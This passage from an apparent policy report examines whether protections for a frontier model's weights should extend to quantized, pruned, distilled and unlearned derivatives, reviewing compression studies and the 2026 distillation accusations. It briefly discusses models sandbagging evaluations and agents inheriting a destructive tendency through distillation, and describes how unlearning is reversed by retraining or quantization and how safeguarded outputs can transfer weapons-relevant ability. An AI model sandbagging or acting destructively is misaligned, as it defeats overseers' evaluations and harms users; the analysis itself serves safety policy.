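Researchers have measured this mostly on public models with far fewer than a trillion parameters. *Quantization Inflates Reasoning* (Lian, Krichene and colleagues, 2026) averaged scores on six reasoning tests, including competition mathematics and programming, for several quantization methods, but used only 30 to 100 questions per test. *UniComp* (von Rad, Cao and Geiger, 2026) compared seven compression methods on more than 40 datasets. *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested quantization down to 2 bits and included GPQA-Diamond, a set of very hard multiple-choice science questions.

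*Analysis of Local Open-Weight LLM Agents on Vulnerability-Reproduction Tasks* (García-Carrasco, Sanchis and colleagues, 2026) is the most relevant study on hazard. It tested models on ten tasks from CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark. In each task, the model gets a program's source code and a description of a known flaw, and has to produce an input that crashes the flawed version but not the repaired one. The study ran each model 30 times, three times per task.

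| Model and test | Source | 16 bits | 8 bits | 4 bits | Fewer bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 27B, CyberGym runs solved of 30 | García-Carrasco and colleagues | 18 | 17 | 19 | – |
| Qwen3.5 35B, CyberGym runs solved of 30 | García-Carrasco and colleagues | 14 | 18 | 15 | – |
| Qwen3 30B, average of six reasoning tests | Lian and colleagues | 74.8% | – | 74.1–77.3% | 64.4–74.7% (3 bits) |
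| Qwen3 4B, average of six reasoning tests | Lian and colleagues | 72.5% | – | 61.2–73.2% | 45.7–67.1% (3 bits) |
| Llama 3.1 8B, hard mathematics | von Rad and colleagues | 30.2% | 24.0% | 19.8–22.0% | – |
| Qwen3 32B, GPQA-Diamond | *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* | 66.2% | – | – | 42.9% (2 bits) |
| Qwen3 8B, GPQA-Diamond | *Extreme Low-Bit Inference in Reasoning Models* | 59.1% | – | – | 17.2% (2 bits) |

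Larger models' scores barely change when the models are quantized to 4 bits. The 27-billion-parameter model shrank from 54 GB to 14 GB and succeeded in one more CyberGym run than before, a difference well within chance. With 30 runs, the interval around such a difference is roughly 25 points either way, so the results are consistent with either no loss or a sizeable one. Scores fall more for small models and on hard tests. At 4 bits, the Llama model kept nearly all of its score on general-knowledge questions but lost about a third of its score on hard mathematics.

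Below 4 bits, the results vary widely. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* (2026) found that rounding to 3 bits severely degraded 12 of 14 models but barely affected one 32-billion-parameter model. The loss also depends on how hard the test is. At 2 bits, Qwen3 32B lost 2.5 points on school-level word problems but 23 on GPQA-Diamond. In *QuantiBias* (2026), a 27-billion-parameter model compressed to an average of 1.13 bits per weight still scored 88% on a broad knowledge exam, against 95% at 16 bits. A developer could not assume that such a copy was harmless just because it was a fourteenth of the size.

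Other studies of security and agent tasks also found small or no detectable losses from quantization. *Toward Cybersecurity-Expert Small Language Models* (2025) reports losses on cybersecurity knowledge questions of under 1% at 8 bits, and about 3% and 4% at 4 bits for models with 4 and 8 billion parameters, respectively. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) found that 4-bit weights had little effect on whether coding agents solved programming problems. *Evaluating Local Language Model Agents for Data Engineering* (2026) compared 16-bit and 4-bit versions of three models. The 16-bit versions scored between 8 points lower and 1.3 points higher than the 4-bit versions, and none of the differences was distinguishable from zero.

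Quantization can damage a model while barely changing its score. In one of the combinations that Jang and colleagues tested, the agent's final score was 66.7% at 16 bits and 65.4% at 4 bits, but the share of its actions that called a tool it did not have rose from 19.5% to 38.3%. The benchmark allows up to ten failed actions per task, so the agent usually recovered. The gap between the two versions grew to 16.7 points when the researchers counted only tasks solved with at most two failures. They found almost no such damage at 8 bits.

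The relevant score depends on what the thief wants to do. For someone writing malicious code offline, the model can fail repeatedly without consequence, so the score that allows for failed attempts matters. Inside a company's network, each failed command may set off an alarm, so the 4-bit copy could be noticeably less useful than the original.

Quantization can also raise a model's hazard score if the model had unlearned something. *Not All 4-bit Quantizers Are Equal* (Kapelinski and Kreutz, 2026) explains this effect, which earlier studies had found. Unlearning often moves each weight only slightly, and rounding can erase the change. On the ruler from the earlier example, with marks 0.05 apart, a weight that unlearning moved from 0.237 to 0.243 rounds to 0.25 either way, so the rounded copy has no trace of the change. The effect can be avoided, since models treated with the unlearning method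 in *KUDA* (2026) scored about the same on hazardous-knowledge questions at 8 and 4 bits. But a developer can't assume that a quantized copy is no more dangerous than the model it came from, which is the ordinary presumption in footnote 6 of OpenAI's framework.

### Does pruning do more damage?

Pruning a model can lower its reasoning scores much more than its knowledge scores. Von Rad and colleagues removed half the weights of Llama 3.1 8B using Wanda, a pruning method that considers how active each weight's inputs are. The pruned model kept 84% of its original score on knowledge tests but only 40% on reasoning tests. On school-level word problems, its score fell from 77% to 19%.

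Ning, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *ACE-Compression*, tested more than 35 compressed versions of six models and also found that quantization preserves more than pruning. Broad academic knowledge survived better than knowledge of rarer facts, especially after pruning. This could matter for hazard evaluations, since details about an unusual pathogen are more like rare facts. A pruned model's average score across many subjects might then overstate how closely it matches the original on hazardous knowledge. *When Reasoning Meets Compression* (2025) likewise found that pruning harms stored knowledge more than quantization does.

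However, the pruning method greatly affects how much ability a model loses. *Capability Scaling-Down Laws for LLM Compression* describes a 4-billion-parameter model cut to 30% of its weights. Its error in predicting mathematical text rose by 20.6 units when the researchers deleted the smallest weights, but by only 2.1 units when they used the Wanda pruning method. Von Rad and colleagues improved some pruned models' reasoning scores by up to half by choosing better sample data for the pruning step. Knowing only that a model was pruned by 50%, we can therefore infer very little about its remaining ability.

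### Broken files and models without a 16-bit version

Some compressed files fail almost completely. In *Broken on Arrival*, Patodiya (2026) ran 305 files from 15 model lines in the official library of Ollama, a popular program for running models on one's own computer. Seven of them solved at most 6 of 164 programming tasks, although higher-precision versions of the same models worked. All seven were low-bit copies of models with at most 4 billion parameters.

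Patodiya then rebuilt five of the files from the original weights, and each rebuild matched the published file exactly, so the fault was in how the files were made and not in corruption. They had been rounded without calibration, the step in which the software runs sample text through the model to find where rounding errors would do the most damage. At three levels of compression, adding calibration raised one 3-billion-parameter model's score from 0 to between 76 and 113 of 164 tasks.

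A thief who stole one of the broken files could not repair it by calibrating it, since calibration needs the unrounded weights. The low score might justify lighter protection for that file, but not for another file of the same size made from the same original. A smaller model in the same family also still worked after being quantized with the same uncalibrated recipe.

These results count against using a simple figure, such as the number of bits, to predict how much a model's abilities have changed. Pacchiardi and colleagues suggest experiments to test whether such a figure is reliable, which would let a developer skip most of the testing. The prediction would be fairly safe at 8 bits, but at 3 bits the size of the model, the method and the calibration can each decide whether the copy works.

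Models like Kimi K3, which the developer trained for 4-bit weights, have no higher-precision original to compare the low-precision file with. Kapelinski and Kreutz note that OpenAI's gpt-oss models store their largest weight matrices in 4 bits, and that Moonshot AI's Kimi K2 Thinking runs in 4 bits, the precision at which the company measured all its published scores. Converting such weights to 16 bits only stores the same values in a longer format. An equality rule can't be applied when the 4-bit file is itself the original, but a threshold rule applies as usual.

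### Why can a low score mislead?

A hazard evaluation measures what a model did under certain conditions, and a thief may create conditions in which it performs better. Elicitation, the effort to bring out a model's full ability, can greatly change the result. OpenAI tests models at their highest settings with its best supporting software, and still regards any single attempt as "a lower bound, rather than a ceiling".

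On CyberGym, a small error can keep a model from solving a task. One of the models that García-Carrasco and colleagues tested identified a flaw in an image program within its first six messages. It then submitted 27 files that failed because each began with the signature of the wrong image format. The model eventually noticed the wrong byte, corrected it, and solved the task. Another model made the same mistake in all 243 of its files and scored zero. A person working with that model might have spotted the error quickly.

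Time limits distort comparisons as well. On the four hardest tasks, the 16-bit version of Qwen3.8 27B succeeded in 4 of 12 runs and the 8-bit version in 8. The 8-bit version ran almost twice as fast, and seven of the 16-bit runs hit the two-hour limit. García-Carrasco and colleagues attribute two of the four extra successes to speed. But compressed models often reason at greater length, so a cap on length can make them look weaker than they are. Lian and colleagues found that two 3-bit versions of a small model used nearly four times as many words on average as the 16-bit version.

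In the damaged combination described above, Jang and colleagues added a prompt that made the 4-bit agent diagnose each failed action before trying again. Its score rose to 71.3%, higher than the 16-bit version scored either without the prompt or with it (68.9%). A developer that gave such a prompt only to the original would have concluded that compression had lowered the model's score by several points.

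A model can also have abilities that ordinary questions don't reveal. Wei, Che and colleagues (2025), in *Best Practices for Biorisk Evaluations on Open-Weight Bio-Foundation Models*, studied models trained on biological sequences instead of ordinary text, whose developers sometimes remove data about dangerous viruses before training. Wei and colleagues found that a model could still contain useful signals about viruses, and that fitting a simple formula to its internal values could extract them. Retraining can also restore abilities, so a score measured without retraining understates what a thief with the weights could get.

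Refusals cause a different error. Suppose a tester asks the original model 100 biology questions. It refuses 70 and answers 30, of which 24 are right, so it scores 24%. Derivative B, which doesn't refuse, answers all 100 and gets 80 right. B seems more than three times as capable, but both models were right on 80% of the questions they answered. To compare their abilities, the tester has to remove refusals from both, as OpenAI does in its tests.

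The same applies to compressed copies. Prosvirnin, Minchenkov and colleagues (2026) point out in *Silent Alarm* that a modified model can keep its benchmark scores while refusing more often, or giving more useful detail where it used to refuse. In *QuantiBias*, however, the refusal rate for directly harmful requests stayed at 98% at every level of compression, so such a shift is far from certain.

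A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. OpenAI's 2025 framework lists it as an area for further research. If a model shows the ability and tendency to sandbag, OpenAI plans to use elicitation that overcomes it or assume a cautious upper bound on the model's ability. When the original and its copy both hide the same ability, an equality rule works better than a threshold rule. Their scores still match, so the copy gets whatever protection the original has. A threshold rule would miss both models if they score below the threshold only because they are sandbagging.

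Tests that are too easy or too hard have the opposite effect and make different models look equal. In two of the ten CyberGym tasks, the reference solution is an empty file, so almost any submission passes. Two others were so hard that all twelve configurations together succeeded in only 3 of 72 runs. Few of the remaining tasks can distinguish good models, and four configurations from two generations tied at 21 of 30. One tied pair was the 16-bit and 8-bit versions of Qwen3.8 27B, even though the 8-bit version did worse on the easier tasks and better on the harder ones.

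High scores can mislead too. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026) notes that a model may have seen similar questions in training, and that success on written tasks may not predict success in a laboratory. It also warns that developers can optimise a model against a benchmark without changing the underlying ability. This is a particular worry for derivative E, the unlearned copy. If its developer adjusted the unlearning until the score on one set of questions dropped, the model may have lost little beyond the answers to those questions.

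Still, the two kinds of error are not equally serious for weight controls. A working attack written during a test shows that the model can produce one, but a failure shows only that this attempt was not enough. A high score is therefore a good reason to add protection to a file, while a low score is a weak reason to remove it.

### Applying the test to the five derivatives

The results below for the test cases use the same threshold of 60 and the same score of 80 for the original. The last row is a model from another company that happens to be as capable as the original.

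| Model | About equal to the original? | Above the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| A: 4-bit copy | Probably | Probably |
| B: non-refusing variant | Yes, without refusals in either score | Yes |
| C: adapter alone | It has no score | It has no score |
| D: student | No, if it scores 45 | No at 45, yes at 65 |
| E: unlearned copy | Yes for cyberattacks, no for biology | Yes for cyberattacks, apparently not for biology |
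| Unrelated rival | Yes | Yes |

The result for A is partly an extrapolation. Larger models have lost less from 4-bit rounding than small ones, and a trillion-parameter model is much larger than those in the table of quantization results, so a serious loss would be surprising. The developer would still have to run the test.

C exposes a gap in the hazard-score test. A tester can load the adapter into the original and score the combination, but the original supplies nearly all of the ability. Subtracting the original's own score would measure what the adapter adds. For an adapter that removes refusals, that difference is close to zero once the tester has taken refusals out of both scores, even though such an adapter is exactly what a thief with the original would want.

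The developer has to assess each hazard area separately, because an average over biology and cyberattacks might put E below the threshold even though it is as good at cyberattacks as ever. Since E's weights are a single file, the developer has to store all of E under the protection that its most dangerous area requires. The low biology score would matter only if E were harmless in every other area and its biology knowledge could not easily be restored.

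The rival model is covered because the test ignores where a model came from. If the developer holds a secret copy of the rival's weights, perhaps under a partnership, covering it makes sense because its theft would do the same harm. But if the rival has published its weights, then under a literal reading of the test the developer must secure a file that anyone can download. The obvious fix is to limit the rule to weights that are not public. The EU's Code does something similar by exempting models inferior to a public one. Requiring that a covered model come from the original would also exclude the rival, but the developer would then need records of each model's origin, which a test of ability was supposed to make unnecessary.

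## Is a distilled model covered if it learned only from the original's outputs?

Derivative D, the 30-billion-parameter student, contains none of the original's weights but may have learned much of what the original can do. Whether a promise to protect the original could cover such a student depends first on who trained it. If the developer did, the student is a file on the developer's servers, and weight controls can apply to it. If an outsider trained it on the original's answers, obtained through a public service, the outsider holds the file. Weight controls cannot prevent this, because the outsider never needed the original's weights.

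The *Issue Brief* (2026) from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group of AI developers, distinguishes "authorized" from "adversarial" distillation. The first happens inside a company or under a permissive licence. In the second, outsiders covertly collect a model's answers, often in breach of its terms of use.

### What can an insider see that an outsider cannot?

At each point in a text, the developer can read the original's probability for every possible next token. An outsider usually sees only the token that the original produced. Suppose the original gives some token a probability of 0.2. To estimate this, an outsider would have to request the same continuation many times and count how often the token appears. After n attempts the standard error is √(0.2 × 0.8/n), so reducing it to 0.02 takes 400 attempts for one token at one position. Distillation in the strict sense is therefore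 impossible through a public service, as Interconnects' *How much does distillation really matter for Chinese LLMs?* points out. Outsiders do something closer to training on synthetic data, meaning text that another model generated.

The developer can also read the reasoning that the original writes before it answers. Most companies hide this reasoning from customers or show only a summary, partly to make distillation harder. Anthropic tested how much better full reasoning is than summaries for training a student, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展* (许, 2026). A student trained on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8 solved 80.4% of SWE-bench Verified, a set of real software bugs. One trained on summaries solved 71.8%, which is 8.6 points lower but still a strong result.

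### How much ability passes to the student?

Early attempts to copy a model from its answers mostly failed. In *The False Promise of Imitating Proprietary LLMs*, Gudibande, Wallace and colleagues (2023) trained open models of up to 13 billion parameters on ChatGPT's answers. Human raters judged about 70% of the imitations' answers to be as good as ChatGPT's or better. But on targeted tests, the imitations closed little or none of the gap to ChatGPT, except on tasks that their training data covered heavily. They had learned ChatGPT's confident, well-organised style but still got facts wrong.

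In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, a reasoning model with 671 billion parameters, together with six students. It trained the students on about 800,000 examples that it had prepared with R1, including long worked solutions. The students saw only text, without R1's probabilities, and started from public Qwen and Llama models. DeepSeek's technical report, *DeepSeek-R1* (2025), gives these scores:

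| Model | AIME 2024 (competition mathematics) | GPQA-Diamond (science) | LiveCodeBench (programming) |
|---|---|---|---|
| R1, the teacher | 79.8% | 71.5% | 65.9% |
| Student, Llama 70B | 70.0% | 65.2% | 57.5% |
| Student, Qwen 32B | 72.6% | 62.1% | 57.2% |
| Student, Qwen 7B | 55.5% | 49.1% | 37.6% |
| Student, Qwen 1.5B | 28.9% | 33.8% | 16.9% |
| Qwen 32B with reinforcement learning instead of distillation | 47.0% | 55.0% | 40.2% |

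The 32-billion-parameter student is about a twentieth of R1's size and reached 91% of R1's score in mathematics and 87% in science. The last row of the table helps to show how much of this the student could have learned without R1. When DeepSeek trained the same Qwen model with large-scale reinforcement learning and none of R1's answers, it scored 25.6 points lower in mathematics than the student. Better starting models and the long worked solutions probably explain most of the change since 2023, although nobody has cleanly separated their effects.

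These are ordinary academic tests, and few researchers have measured dangerous abilities in students. Kaunismaa, Griffin and colleagues (2026), in *Eliciting Harmful Capabilities by Fine-Tuning On Safeguarded Outputs*, did so for chemical weapons. They trained a public model, Llama 3.3 70B, only on harmless answers from Claude 3.5 Sonnet, and it recovered about 39% of the gap in performance between itself and a Claude with its safeguards bypassed. Their measure is

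recovered share = (student − starting model) / (teacher − starting model)

where each term is a score on the same tasks. The share was larger when the teacher was more capable. It was also larger when the student trained directly on harmful material, so Claude's refusals reduced the transfer without preventing it.

The figure is rough because it rests on eight tasks, which another AI model graded. In a check on four of the tasks, the grader's choice of the better of two answers matched human experts' choice 88% of the time, but it detected only about half of the mistakes the researchers had planted. Some of the student's apparent gain may therefore come from instructions that wouldn't work.

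The share of the gap between a public model and the original that a student recovers also doesn't determine whether the student is dangerous enough to protect. In the recurring example, the original scores 80 on a hazard evaluation and the threshold is 60. A student that starts from a public model scoring 30 and recovers 39% of the gap scores 30 + 0.39 × 50 = 49.5, below the threshold. If the public model had scored 50, the student would score 50 + 0.39 × 30 = 61.7, above the threshold. As public models improve, recovering the same share of the gap puts more students above the threshold.

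Anthropic's *Threat intelligence report September 2026* (2026) describes a finding from the company's own research that a student can gain dangerous abilities in biology or cyberattacks even when the answers it trained on contain little about either subject, because general reasoning carries over. Anthropic gives no scores and has a commercial interest in discouraging distillation, but the finding is consistent with what Kaunismaa and colleagues measured. A developer therefore cannot assume that a student is harmless because its training text excluded biology.

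The developer also cannot assume that the student is weaker than the teacher. Interconnects describes a period when Claude Sonnet was ahead of the larger Claude Opus, and attributes much of this to Anthropic having distilled Sonnet well from versions of Opus. Anthropic has not confirmed that account, but it is possible, since a developer can train the student on only the teacher's best answers and then train it further.

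### Can a student learn something its training text doesn't contain?

In *Subliminal Learning*, Cloud, Le and colleagues (2025) told GPT-4.1 nano that it loved owls and had it continue lists of random-looking numbers. They removed any answer that contained something other than numbers, then fine-tuned a fresh copy of the same model on the rest. Before this, the copy named the owl as its favourite animal 12% of the time. After training on numbers alone, it did so more than 60% of the time. The same procedure transmitted a tendency to give harmful advice, even when the researchers also removed numbers with bad associations, such as 666.

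The effect usually vanished when teacher and student came from different base models. For example, training a Qwen model on numbers generated by GPT-4.1 nano did not pass on the trait. The exception was GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which had started from the same initial weights.

A short calculation shows why the starting weights matter. Let d be the small change that turned the shared starting weights into the teacher's, and let J be the table of how much each output moves when each weight moves. On any input, the teacher's outputs differ from the student's by about J·d. One small training step to reduce the squared difference moves the student's weights by η·Jᵀ·J·d, where η is the step size. The overlap between this movement and the teacher's own change is

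d · (η·Jᵀ·J·d) = η·‖J·d‖²

which cannot be negative. So the step moves the student towards the teacher or leaves it where it is, whatever the input was about. If the two models began from different random weights, their hidden units are arranged differently, and correcting the same output error changes unrelated parts of the student.

Cloud and colleagues also transferred an ability this way, though in a tiny network. They trained a teacher network to recognise handwritten digits. They then gave a student network the same starting weights and trained it on images of pure noise to imitate extra outputs of the teacher that had nothing to do with digits. The student then identified more than half of real digits correctly, compared with 10% for guessing. A student with different starting weights did not learn to recognise digits.

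In language models, the effect is easy to disrupt. Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026), in *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, repeated the animal experiments and found that the trait passed only when the student trained through an adapter of a suitable rank, and not with full fine-tuning. The trait also depended on the instructions at the start of a conversation. One student mentioned wolves in 8.9% of its answers before training. After training, it did so in 50.4% when the instructions matched those used in training, but in only 12.9% when the researchers removed them. The title slightly overstates the case, because the effect also appeared in the digit network, which had no adapter. Still, if a developer fully fine-tunes a large student, the student probably has little risk of picking up traits this way.

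Traits can also pass through data that looks relevant and safe. *Subliminal Transfer of Unsafe Behaviors in AI Agent Distillation* (2026) examined agents distilled from a teacher model that tended to delete things. Keyword filters and a separate auditor failed to keep this tendency out of the students. The students tended to act destructively in ambiguous situations but mostly obeyed explicit prohibitions, acting destructively in 0–3% of protected tasks in nearly every test. The study recommends including a model's distillation history in safety audits.

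These experiments mean that weight controls cannot treat descent through outputs and descent through weights as fully separate, because a teacher's text can carry more to a student that shares its starting weights than to an unrelated one. Documented descent does not cover a student that began from the same base model as the original, since that student is the original's sibling. Its training text may also look harmless, yet hidden transfer is most likely in this kind of student. A developer's records should therefore list both what a student started from and which model wrote its training data. The evidence is too fragile to support covering every such student automatically, and nobody has shown that help with weapons can pass through lists of numbers.

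### The dispute over large-scale distillation

In 2026, outsiders' students became an international quarrel. On the day in February when the Frontier Model Forum published its brief, Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accused three Chinese companies of collecting over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. By September the company had added four more names and much larger numbers:

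| Company | Exchanges, February report | Exchanges, September report |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | 150,000 | 12.1 million in 14 days |
| Moonshot AI | 3.4 million | 23 million from May to July |
| MiniMax | 13 million | No figure |
| Alibaba | – | 151 million from May to July |
| Zhipu (Z.ai) | – | 3.4 million in 17 days |
| Xiaomi | – | 400,000 in 20 days |
| SenseTime | – | No figure; bought transcripts from resellers |

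Interconnects guessed that each exchange in the February figures might hold 10,000 to 25,000 tokens. At that length, Alibaba's 151 million exchanges would total 1.5 to 3.8 trillion tokens, compared with the 2 trillion used by the developer of derivative D. The real exchanges may have been much shorter or highly repetitive, but it is no longer obvious that an outsider collecting outputs on this scale would have too little text.

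Other accusations fit the same pattern. Anthropic had already written to American lawmakers about Alibaba in June, as Lawfare reported, and *OpenAI accuses top Chinese lab of distilling models* (Ruberry, 2026) covered OpenAI's complaint against Moonshot in late September. That month the National Security Agency, the cybersecurity agency CISA and the FBI issued a joint advisory (2026) on distillation. The agencies named six companies and called distillation the core of the companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement".

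The accused companies had not responded by 20 July, according to *Китайці стверджують, що не крали іноземні ШІ технології*, a Ukrainian news report by Сизов (2026). China's commerce ministry did respond, calling the advisory groundless and describing distillation as a neutral, common practice that American companies also use (Chen and Li, 2026, *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*, in the state-run Global Times). It threatened countermeasures if Washington acted against Chinese companies. Beijing also accused American companies of training on Chinese models' outputs, according to Deccan Chronicle's *Beijing Accuses US AI Firms of Training Models on Chinese Examples* (2026).

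Independent researchers disputed the size of the effect. *AI experts blast US claims of 'IP theft' by Moonshot's Kimi K3* (Shen, 2026) quotes several who saw no evidence that Moonshot had built its K3 model by distillation. Interconnects described DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges as negligible and the larger campaigns as useful but not crucial, partly because the best models now depend on reinforcement learning. In reinforcement learning, a model has to learn from its own attempts, so another model's answers cannot replace most of that computing.

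Parts of the agencies' account conflict with the models' release dates. The agencies list GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models that DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, and Sonnet 4.5 came out that autumn, so neither can have contributed to the R1 of January 2025. The agencies also say Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic released Fable 5 in June 2026 and K3 appeared in mid-July, so Fable's answers could have shaped only the last few weeks of K3's training. Fine-tuning usually happens in those weeks, so the claim is possible, but Fable's data can hardly explain most of K3's abilities.

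Anthropic can count requests in its own logs, so its figures are good evidence of large-scale harvesting, though it had to infer who was behind the accounts. The figures are poor evidence of how much any student model improved. Measuring that would require training the same model with and without the harvested answers, as DeepSeek roughly did with its Qwen students.

Government action has so far focused on access to outputs. The White House committed in the spring to combating distillation of American models, and Fudan University (2026) interprets the US government's memo on the subject as a response to the industry's complaints. Osmonbekov (2026) noted in June, in *Anthropic’s Alibaba fight raises a trillion-dollar question for IPO*, that existing export controls did not cover unauthorised distillation. The agencies' advisory recommends that companies detect suspicious accounts, subtly alter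 the answers given to suspected distillers, and share information with one another, none of which concerns the storage of weights.

A company could meet RAND's highest security level and still have its model's abilities copied through the answers it sells. Limiting who gets answers and what the answers contain seems to help. Anthropic reports that it had seen no distillation attempts against Mythos 5, which only selected organisations can use. It also reports that Zhipu gave up trying to extract cyber skills from Fable 5 because of that model's safeguards, then turned to two models whose safeguards it judged weaker, Opus 4.6 and one from another American company. Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (2026) estimates that newer measures cut the data distillers collect by 90 to 99%.

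A developer could not keep a promise to secure the weights of every student of the original model. If the agencies are right about K3, it is a derivative of Fable 5, but Anthropic cannot encrypt a file on Moonshot's servers. The vetoed California bill SB 1047 sensibly required developers to secure only the derivatives they controlled. When an outsider trains a student, the developer should report it as a failure of access controls.

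### Students that developers publish themselves

Some developers protect their large models but release smaller ones. The Future of Life Institute, a non-profit that compares AI companies' safety practices, lists OpenAI and Google DeepMind as protecting their frontier weights while releasing "non-frontier" ones. OpenAI has released gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, and Google has released the Gemma family.

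Google and OpenAI both state that they used distillation. Google's technical report on Gemma 2 (2024) describes training the 2- and 9-billion-parameter versions on a larger model's probabilities. For Gemma 3 (2025), Google distilled every size by sampling 256 of the teacher's probabilities for each token, and no outsider could have done this through an ordinary public service. OpenAI's model card for gpt-oss (2025) mentions "large-scale distillation and reinforcement learning". Neither company names the teacher behind the final models in these documents. Google presents Gemma 3 as built from the same research and technology as its Gemini 2.0 models, so a Gemini teacher is likely but unconfirmed. Meta, by contrast, named Llama 4 Behemoth, a then unreleased model with nearly two trillion parameters, in April 2025 as the teacher of Llama 4 Maverick, whose weights it published.

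A company loses control of a student model's weights once it publishes them, so these companies evidently do not think that a promise to protect a frontier model extends to everything trained on its outputs. They base the decision to publish on capability. Before releasing gpt-oss, OpenAI tested the larger model, including a version fine-tuned for biology and cyberattacks, and concluded that it did not reach the High threshold in either area. This approach is defensible, but without the teacher's name, nobody outside the company can compare the student with the teacher or check how much of a protected model's ability the published weights contain.

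### Is derivative D covered?

The shared-parameter test still doesn't cover D. It would cover a version of D that started as a pruned copy of the original, even if both versions scored the same and a thief had no reason to prefer either.

The capability-equivalence test depends on measurements that the developer has to make. Earlier examples gave D a score of 45 or 65 against the original's 80. Results from the R1 students suggest that the higher figure is realistic for a model of this size. If D kept 87 to 91% of the original's hazard score, as the 32-billion-parameter student did in science and mathematics, it would score between 70 and 73, well above the threshold of 60. D might score lower, because the R1 student was built on a public model that already contained a great deal of knowledge, and hazard evaluations may test rarer knowledge that a small model can't store.

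Under the recovery-cost test, coverage depends on whether D is a better starting point than the models anyone can download. If D scores 45 on the hazard evaluation and a public model of the same size scores 50, a thief gains nothing by stealing D. If D scores 70 and no public model comes close, D may save the thief a lot of work, either as a model to train further or as a teacher for a larger one. Stealing D would also give the thief its full probabilities, which the company never released through its public service.

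When D is new, the developer knows that it learned from a guarded model but does not yet know how capable it is. The protective default suggested for descendants would therefore suit D too, if the developer's logs record which model wrote the training text.

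## Is a copy covered if the original's capabilities are cheap to recover from it?

Derivative E, the unlearned copy, does badly on biology questions, but a thief with its weights can train it further. If a day of training restores the knowledge, the low score is no reason to guard the file less. The recovery-cost test therefore measures how much a thief would have to spend to make a derivative as capable as the original.

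A derivative's recovery cost is the least anyone would have to spend to use it to produce a model that scores within a stated margin of the original on hazard evaluations, such as 5 points in each hazard area. Spending includes computing, training data and skilled labour. A thief may combine the stolen file with anything public, such as open models and published datasets.

The cost of recovering the original's capabilities from a derivative means little to the developer without the cost of reaching them from a free model. Suppose recovery from the derivative costs $2 million. If starting from a free model also costs $2 million, stealing the derivative saves the thief nothing. If it costs $200 million, the theft saves $198 million. *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?* (Deeb and Roger, 2024) describes the same difficulty in research on unlearning. Researchers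 often count how many training steps bring the lost knowledge back, but without a baseline they can't tell whether a given count is high or low.

The natural baseline is the best public model, meaning the one from which recovery is cheapest. A derivative's head start is the amount it saves the thief:

head start = cost from the best public model − cost from the derivative

Suppose the public route costs $20 million, and recovering the original's capabilities costs $0.2 million from one derivative and $18 million from another. The original needs no recovery, so its head start is the full $20 million. The first derivative's head start is $19.8 million, or 99% of the original's, and the second's is $2 million, or 10%. Both derivatives might get the same score on today's hazard evaluations. If the developer covers every model with a head start above $3 million, it has to guard the first derivative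 like the original but can relax its controls on the second.

The head start from a stolen file is never negative, because a thief can ignore the file and take the public route, and it never exceeds the full cost of that route. Once public models catch up with the original, neither the original nor any derivative gives a head start. The EU Code's exemption for models inferior to a public one rests on similar reasoning.

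The developer should also estimate the cost of raising a copy's capabilities to the developer's own danger threshold. In the recurring example, the original scores 80 and the threshold is 60. A student might be cheap to bring up to 61 even if bringing it up to 80 would be very expensive.

### How much does it cost to restore a pruned model?

Pruning can cut a model's reasoning scores by more than half, but a little retraining can often repair the damage. The best-documented cases are Nvidia's Minitron models from 2024. For the first of them, described in *Compact Language Models via Pruning and Knowledge Distillation* (2024), Nvidia pruned a larger model to 8 billion parameters and retrained it on one-fortieth as many tokens as an earlier model of that size had needed.

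In *LLM Pruning and Distillation in Practice*, Sreenivas, Muralidharan and colleagues (2024) pruned and distilled two models from other companies without those companies' training data. They cut Llama 3.1 8B to 4.5 billion parameters and retrained it on 94 billion tokens, compared with the 15 trillion Meta had used for the full model. The smaller model scored 60.5% on the multiple-choice exam MMLU, against 65.3% for its parent, and 41.2% on school-level word problems, against 48.6%. They also cut Mistral NeMo from 12 billion to 8 billion parameters and retrained it on 380 billion tokens. That model slightly outscored its parent on both tests.

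Von Rad and colleagues estimate that the work on the Llama model took 2.3 to 7.5 days on about 256 GPUs. This includes training the unpruned parent on 100 billion tokens to adapt it to the Nvidia team's own data. At an assumed rental price of $2.50 per GPU-hour, the work would cost $35,000 to $115,000. It used about 1.2% of the compute that Meta used to train Llama 3.1 8B, by the formula in the European Commission's guidelines.

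If the same fraction held for the trillion-parameter original in the running example, restoring a pruned copy would cost about $2.6 million, compared with about $210 million to train the original again. This is a long extrapolation. The Nvidia team also measured general abilities, whereas hazard evaluations may depend on rarer facts that pruning damages more.

A thief might also have to pay more than Nvidia did to recover the original's capabilities. Sreenivas and colleagues trained each pruned model to match the output probabilities of its unpruned parent. Someone who stole only the pruned file would not have the parent and could use ordinary training instead, but this worked less well in the team's comparison. Recovery is therefore cheaper for an employee who can also run the original than for an outsider who has only the pruned file.

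### Does unlearning remove knowledge or hide it?

Deeb and Roger made models unlearn a set of facts, then retrained them on some of those facts and tested them on the rest. They chose largely independent facts, so that learning one would not help a model guess another. If unlearning had erased the facts, the models should still have failed on the ones left out of the retraining.

Retraining the unlearned models on 628 questions brought their accuracy to at least 88% of the original model's after the same retraining. This held for all three unlearning methods tested, mainly on Llama 3 8B. The percentage slightly overstates the recovery, because guessing on four-option questions already scores 25%, which is 36% of the accuracy of a model that gets 70% right. Even so, most of the knowledge was evidently still in the weights. A thief might not even need questions on the hazardous subject. In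 *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Cooper Stickland (2024) almost completely restored two unlearned models' performance by training them on unrelated data.

Quantization can restore unlearned knowledge without any training. *Catastrophic Failure of LLM Unlearning via Quantization* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2024) tested unlearning methods designed to leave a model's other abilities intact. The unlearned models kept 21% of the targeted knowledge on average, which rose to 83% after 4-bit quantization.

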